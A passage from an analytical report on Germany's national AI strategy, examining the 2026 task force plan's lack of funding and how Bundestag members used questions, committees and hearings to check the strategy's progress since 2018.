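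The organisation attributed this to the task force, which consisted only of ministries. It was also puzzled that the plan hardly mentioned EU laws, including the AI Act. Leisegang (2026), in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, likewise complained that the summit had been about growth and the use of data when it should have discussed how society wants to regulate AI. Menhard (2026), in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, reported that the organisers had left civil society groups out or moved them to side events.

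The critics are right about funding. The government wrote in the report that its targets and measures were not funding decisions and did not anticipate any budget. They also do not bind the Länder or local authorities, whose help the government needs to reach its targets. The government set many more targets in 2026 than in 2018, but it pledged no money, whereas in 2018 it had pledged a large sum. Some of the measures may still receive money through the Hightech Agenda, but the government had already planned to spend that money.

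The objection that the plan relabels existing measures is weaker. A task force that starts with an inventory will end up with many existing measures, and bringing them together can be worthwhile if someone then drops the ones that do not work. Menzel (2026), in *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag*, described the result as the task force's first joint roadmap. Hesse (2026), in *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden*, reported that the task force is to continue, with state secretaries meeting at least once a quarter to review progress. Whether the public will see the results of these reviews matters more than how often they take place.

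The government argued in the report that the next 12 to 18 months would decide whether Germany could keep up, and that countries without their own technology, skills and infrastructure would depend on decisions made elsewhere. The digital ministry had similarly argued in a Bundestag speech in March, printed in the Bundesregierung's *Bulletin Nr. 30-1* (2026), that Germany had to build AI, not just buy and use it. Wildberger expects AI to give the economy a strong boost but sees a risk that it will make it harder for young people to start a career, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI* (2026).

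If the next 18 months are decisive, a plan without a budget is a poor response. The deadline also falls a year after the current parliamentary term is due to end in 2029, so a different government may have to answer for the results. The same happened with the AI strategy, as the government changed twice between its adoption and its 2025 deadline.

### From world leader to catching up

In 2018 the government wanted Germany to become a world leader in AI research. By November 2026 it said it was concerned that the United States and China were pulling further ahead, and it aimed to narrow the gap. Private investors put about 286 billion dollars into AI in the United States in 2025 and 3.9 billion in Germany, according to the report that Grams IT cited.

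In February 2026 the Bundesregierung still wrote of returning Germany to the top of the world in technology, and in the May roadmap it aimed to make the country one of the leading locations for data centres. But it also hopes to reduce Germany's distance from the two leaders, which in effect means competing for third place. Third place would still be an improvement on the rankings EFI found, which were fifth in AI publications and seventh in AI companies.

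## How members of the Bundestag checked progress

Members of the Bundestag can make the government answer questions about the AI strategy, but questions alone cannot make it set targets, and members usually get no figures if the government has not collected any. Since 2018 they have learned a fair amount by asking narrow questions about money, posts and dates, but very little by asking whether the strategy was working.

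### What each instrument can obtain

| Instrument | Who uses it | What it can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary debate | Parliamentary groups, by putting a motion or topic on the agenda | Public statements by ministers, with a full transcript | Ministers choose which points to address |
| Minor interpellation | A parliamentary group | Written answers to a long list of questions | No debate follows, and the government can refer to earlier answers |
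| Written question | Any member, up to four a month | A short answer, normally within a week | Little room for detail |
| Committee session | The committee's members | Oral reports from the ministries, with follow-up questions | Usually closed to the public |
| Hearing | A committee | Opinions from outside experts, in public | Experts do not have the government's internal figures |
| Study commission | Members and outside experts together | A report with recommendations | The government does not have to follow them |

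The government has a constitutional duty to answer members' questions, with some exceptions, for example to protect the rights of third parties. In its reply to an interpellation on lobbying, *Einflussnahme von Interessenvertreterinnen und Interessenvertretern auf die Umsetzung der KI-Strategie* (Deutscher Bundestag), it declined to name the people who had taken part in meetings and events. When the CDU/CSU asked in *Veröffentlichung, Umsetzung und Einordnung des Künstliche Intelligenz Aktionsplans* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2023) which representatives of the AI industry the research minister had met, the government replied that there was no requirement to record all such meetings and that nobody had done so.

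The CDU/CSU got more informative answers in that interpellation when it asked about numbers. It thought the minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, had announced 150 further AI professorships, but the government made clear that all 150 already existed. The government could give the ministry's costs for only two of the programmes funding them: about 120,000 euros per professorship a year in the tenure-track programme, and about 710,000 for a Humboldt professorship.

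The group also asked whether the ministry's list of AI spending for 2022 contained mistakes. The ministry explained that it had changed how it counted. Until 2022 it had reported only its share of the strategy's additional money, but with the AI Action Plan it began to include other projects clearly related to AI, so its figures for 2022 and for later years were only partly comparable. Without the question, a reader could easily have mistaken the effect of the new method for an increase in spending.

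### The dispute over measuring success

The argument about indicators began before the government adopted the strategy. In September 2018, *Erfolgsmessung von KI-Strategien*, a paper from the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (Heumann and Zahn 2018), distinguished two kinds of indicator. Input indicators cover the measures a government takes to reach a goal. Output indicators show whether it has reached the goal, for example through the number of AI researchers or the presence of German research at leading conferences. Heumann and Zahn found no discussion of such indicators in the key points that the cabinet had adopted in July.

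The Free Democrats (FDP), then in opposition, put this criticism to the government in an interpellation on a planned Franco-German research centre, *Zukunft des geplanten deutsch-französischen Zentrums für Künstliche Intelligenz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2018). Two weeks after the cabinet adopted the strategy, the government replied that the criticism did not apply because the strategy had 14 goals and 12 fields of action. It saw little point in detailed output criteria for the time being, because AI was developing so quickly. It also quoted the think tank's remark that questions of definitions and indicators can seem too specialised in a broad public debate, although the think tank's paper as a whole argued for measuring success.

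Because AI develops quickly, indicators should be revised often, but its speed does not justify having none. The government's answer on professorships in the same paper shows the practical effect of lacking them. The government had no count of existing AI chairs to compare with its target, because official statistics do not normally cover subfields of computer science.

The Greens made the broadest criticism in an interpellation of more than fifty questions, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schwerpunkte und stringente Umsetzung der Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz der Bundesregierung* (2019). They granted that the strategy described many of the challenges correctly, but argued that it lacked the core of any strategy, namely clear priorities, and goals with dates and indicators. They feared that the government would repeat the mistakes of the Digital Agenda, the previous government's programme for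 digital policy.

The government answered on 1 February 2019 that it had set priorities, above all research and its transfer into practice. It refused to rank fields of application, arguing that nobody could predict where AI would matter most and that a ranking would narrow the options. This position is reasonable for early research but less convincing for a programme with a fixed sum and an end date, since the ministries have to choose between fields when they divide up the money.

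The Greens also asked whether Germany needed a new body to carry out the strategy, like the one Britain had created. The government thought coordination between the ministries was enough. It did not set up the AI task force until 2026.

On more specific points, the Bundestag paper is revealing:

- **Money for 2019.** Of the 500 million euros in the 2019 budget, only 50 million was for spending that year. The other 450 million was permission to enter into commitments for later years. The ministries could not use any of it until they had agreed on an overall plan.
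- **The Länder.** The government had not coordinated the strategy with them, although it needed them for the professorships. It promised talks soon and gave no date for filling the posts.
- **The twelve centres.** Asked how it had arrived at this number, the government listed seven existing centres and did not explain the figure.
- **Energy.** The government had a forecast that data centres' electricity use would rise from 14 to 17 terawatt-hours by 2030, but did not know how much of this was due to AI. It had no specific measures planned to reduce AI's consumption.

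The Bundestag debated the strategy on 15 February 2019, two weeks after this answer. In the debate, Karliczek dropped the reservations about the 100 professorships that the government had kept in its written texts. Although a debate puts a minister on record, a written answer is often the better guide to what the government has decided.

In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zwei Jahre KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung* of November 2020, the FDP complained that the government had published an interim report without first setting any criteria for success, and was now adding two billion euros. Asked about monitoring, the government replied that each ministry checked its own spending under the normal budget rules. Such checks can show that a ministry spent money lawfully, but not what the strategy as a whole achieved. The government also could not name any benchmarks for the two billion, which still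 had no spending plan.

The same interpellation did produce some figures on results. More than 50 AI trainers were working with smaller companies, compared with the promised minimum of 20 for 2019. The economics ministry's AI innovation competition had drawn proposals from 170 groups of companies and researchers, and the ministry was funding 20 large projects of more than ten million euros each. The government said it had no precise count of AI researchers in Germany, and no complete figures on AI start-ups founded out of research institutes, because there was no common definition of either.

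The AfD asked about the 2020 update in February 2021. In *Fortschreibung der KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung*, Cotar, Espendiller and Schulz asked which indicators the government used, whether anyone outside the government had evaluated the strategy, and whether the three lead ministries were competing for responsibility. They also cited a research ministry figure showing that universities had filled 26 of the 100 professorships by October 2020. This was a slow start after almost two years, though the programme later reported 150 posts.

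### The Digital Committee's small part

The Bundestag refers a motion to one lead committee, which prepares the recommendation for the plenary, and often to other committees that only give an opinion. The research committee tended to lead on the AI strategy, in line with the research ministry's large share of the work, although the Digital Committee might seem the more natural choice because it deals with digital policy across all ministries. Committees normally meet in private unless they decide otherwise.

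The FDP-Fraktion's motion *Technologische Mündigkeit gewährleisten* (2021) called on the government to speed up the strategy and described its projects as still uncoordinated. The plenary debated the motion on 16 April 2021. In a speech printed by the Bundesregierung (2021), Karliczek defended her ministry's record, saying that it identified future technologies and advanced them with research funding, and that she had pushed for the Future Package alongside the short-term stimulus. Larger investments do not settle the FDP's questions about coordination and pace.

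On 5 May the research, economic affairs and digital committees all considered the motion and recommended rejecting it. Every group except the FDP voted against it, including the Greens, who had sharply criticised the strategy two years earlier. The motion contained many other demands, from data protection to competition law, so the vote does not show how well members thought the government was carrying out the strategy.

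The research committee's report on the motion, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Technologische Mündigkeit gewährleisten* (2021), appeared seven weeks later. For the Digital Committee, it gives only the date, the session number and the vote. For the research committee, which also discussed the 2020 update that day, there is a summary of what the government and the groups said:

- The FDP praised the update's longer list of projects and the extra two billion euros. It criticised the slow flow of money and the lack of figures on who used the government's information services. It had also counted 23 sentences beginning with "We want".
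- The CDU/CSU, a governing party, welcomed the money but warned against fragmentation among the three lead ministries. It asked how many professorships there were in the various fields of AI.
- The AfD asked how many of the 100 professorships universities had filled. It said that there had been only a handful in 2020, which does not fit the ministry's figure of 26 for that October.

These were good questions, and members of a governing party asked some of them too. The government also gave details, such as 50 million euros up to 2025 for six hubs in health care. But a summary published weeks later is a poor substitute for a transcript, because it doesn't show an exchange word for word or where a minister avoided a question.

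The research committee also led on an AfD motion for a central AI campus (Deutscher Bundestag, *Jetzt einen zentralen KI-Campus als Leuchtturmprojekt gründen*, 2021). The AfD, too, complained of uncoordinated funding. In the next parliamentary term the Digital Committee had a larger subject, the Digital Strategy of 2022, but members had to ask for information about it. In November 2023 they used an interpellation printed by the Bundestag to ask when the government planned to brief the committee on its monitoring of the strategy, and how far it had got with each of the 135 targets.

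There is little public record of the Digital Committee's own work on the AI strategy. Members may have pressed the ministries hard in closed meetings, but the public cannot tell. A later committee would have to read the internal minutes to find out what the government promised.

### What became of the study commission's advice

The study commission on AI began work in September 2018, two months before the cabinet adopted the strategy. Its members and outside experts worked in project groups on separate topics, according to *Enquete-Kommission KI veröffentlicht Ergebnisse*, a post by Andreas Steier, a CDU member of the commission. The commission delivered its final report to the Bundestag in October 2020 as printed paper 19/23700. The report made numerous recommendations, many of them for the public sector.

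The cabinet adopted the 2020 update only about five weeks later, so its text must already have been largely finished. On 11 November the government nevertheless told the FDP, in the paper printed by the Bundestag, that it had followed the commission's work closely and taken its results into account. This is possible, because the project groups had presented results earlier. In May 2021 the government repeated to the research committee that the update already reflected the recommendations, but it did not name any of them on either occasion.

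In February 2021, Cotar and AfD colleagues had asked how the government had used the recommendations, and at which points in the text. Readers would need that detail to check the claim, since the government and the commission could easily have arrived at similar ideas independently.

Five years later, in an interpellation from November 2025, Die Linke (the Left party) pointed out that federal ministries and agencies were already using more than 200 AI applications, and complained that the government had still not put the commission's recommendations for the public sector into practice. The count of AI applications came from one of the party's earlier interpellations. Die Linke had obtained something close to an inventory of the government's AI systems by asking about the subject repeatedly since 2022.

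### One answer in detail: printed paper 20/10712

The CDU/CSU's interpellation of March 2024 is best known for its figures on the five billion euros. Most of its ten questions, however, were about the revision of the AI strategy that the research ministry had announced with its AI Action Plan. The Bundesregierung replied as follows:

| What the CDU/CSU asked | What the government answered |
|---|---|
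| How much money had it paid out and committed? | Precise totals |
| Did it still plan to revise the strategy, by when and with what priorities? | A reference to an answer from September 2023 |
| Which ministries were in charge? | The three lead ministries |
| How often had they invited the other ministries to talks on the revision? | A table with nine entries |
| How much money was available for new AI grants in 2024 and 2025? | References to four earlier answers; no figure yet for 2025 |
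| Did the labour, economics and digital ministries plan action plans of their own? | The lead ministries were working together and with the OECD |
| How much money would a revised strategy need? | Budget planning was not finished |

Jana Schimke, a CDU/CSU member, asked the government in a written question whether it intended to update the strategy across all ministries, how and by when, and if not, why not (Deutscher Bundestag, 2023, p. 137). The government replied in three sentences that it was concentrating on carrying out the existing strategy, that funding for it would last until the end of 2025, and that it was also working on "readjusting" its AI priorities, partly with the OECD.

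The government's three-sentence answer contains no date, no priorities and no clear yes or no. The government had already referred the CDU/CSU to the same sentences in November 2023, so it used them as its answer three times in about six months. Referring to an earlier answer is legitimate when that answer settles the question, but this one lacked the information members were asking for.

The group had asked about talks on the revision. The government listed talks about the strategy in a table with nine entries, and added that they had also touched on "aspects" of the revision. Only two entries are specifically about the AI strategy: a meeting of department heads in April 2023 and a set of five workshops that July. Five others are meetings of state secretaries, the officials directly below the ministers, on digital policy in general. The remaining two are cabinet retreats at Schloss Meseberg,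 the government's guest house.

The list includes no meeting devoted to the AI strategy in the eight months before the answer. Officials may have continued the work by email or in smaller groups, and they were waiting for the OECD's review. Still, a revision about to reach the cabinet would normally have left more of a record.

The government gave its least satisfactory answer to the question about other action plans. The CDU/CSU had asked about three ministries separately, but the government answered with a single paragraph about cooperation among the lead ministries, which did not mention the digital ministry. A ministry preparing a plan would have had little reason to hide it, so there were probably no other plans.

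The federal government had been similarly evasive a month earlier, when the AfD asked what the coalition had meant by strengthening AI investment "measurably", and whether this referred to absolute or relative figures. The government replied that both more investment and better use of it could help make Germany a leading location for AI, but it gave no figure against which to measure the increase.

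Mario Brandenburg, the state secretary who signed the answer to Schimke, had himself questioned the government as an FDP member in opposition. He had signed the 2018 and 2020 questions about measuring success, and the 2021 motion calling for faster implementation.

### From the 2024 hearings to 2026

On 15 May 2024, eight weeks after the answer to the CDU/CSU, two committees held hearings. The research committee's hearing was on a CDU/CSU motion on AI (printed paper 20/8414). The Digital Committee's was on the EU's AI Act, but the committee also asked the experts in its questionnaire how important an updated AI strategy would be. Its members evidently still regarded the revision as an open question, though only the government could have told them when to expect a new strategy.

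After the 2025 election, parties again switched between government and opposition. In December 2025 the government answered an interpellation from the Greens on AI in research. The Bundestag paper gives the count of 20 Humboldt professorships, so a narrow question had again produced a usable number. The plenary debated several motions on AI in June 2026 and held a further debate in September at the Greens' request.

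Members also asked about individual projects. On 9 April 2026 Moritz Heuberger submitted a written question about the prototype of an AI-based platform for public services, which the software company SAP and Deutsche Telekom were to build. He asked what it would cost and how many working days the government had planned for. The reply, Jarzombek (2026), in *Schriftliche Frage des Abgeordneten Dr. Moritz Heuberger*, is dated 16 April. Thomas Jarzombek signed it as a state secretary in the new digital ministry. In 2023, as an opposition member, he had used a written question to obtain a list of the government's AI spending.
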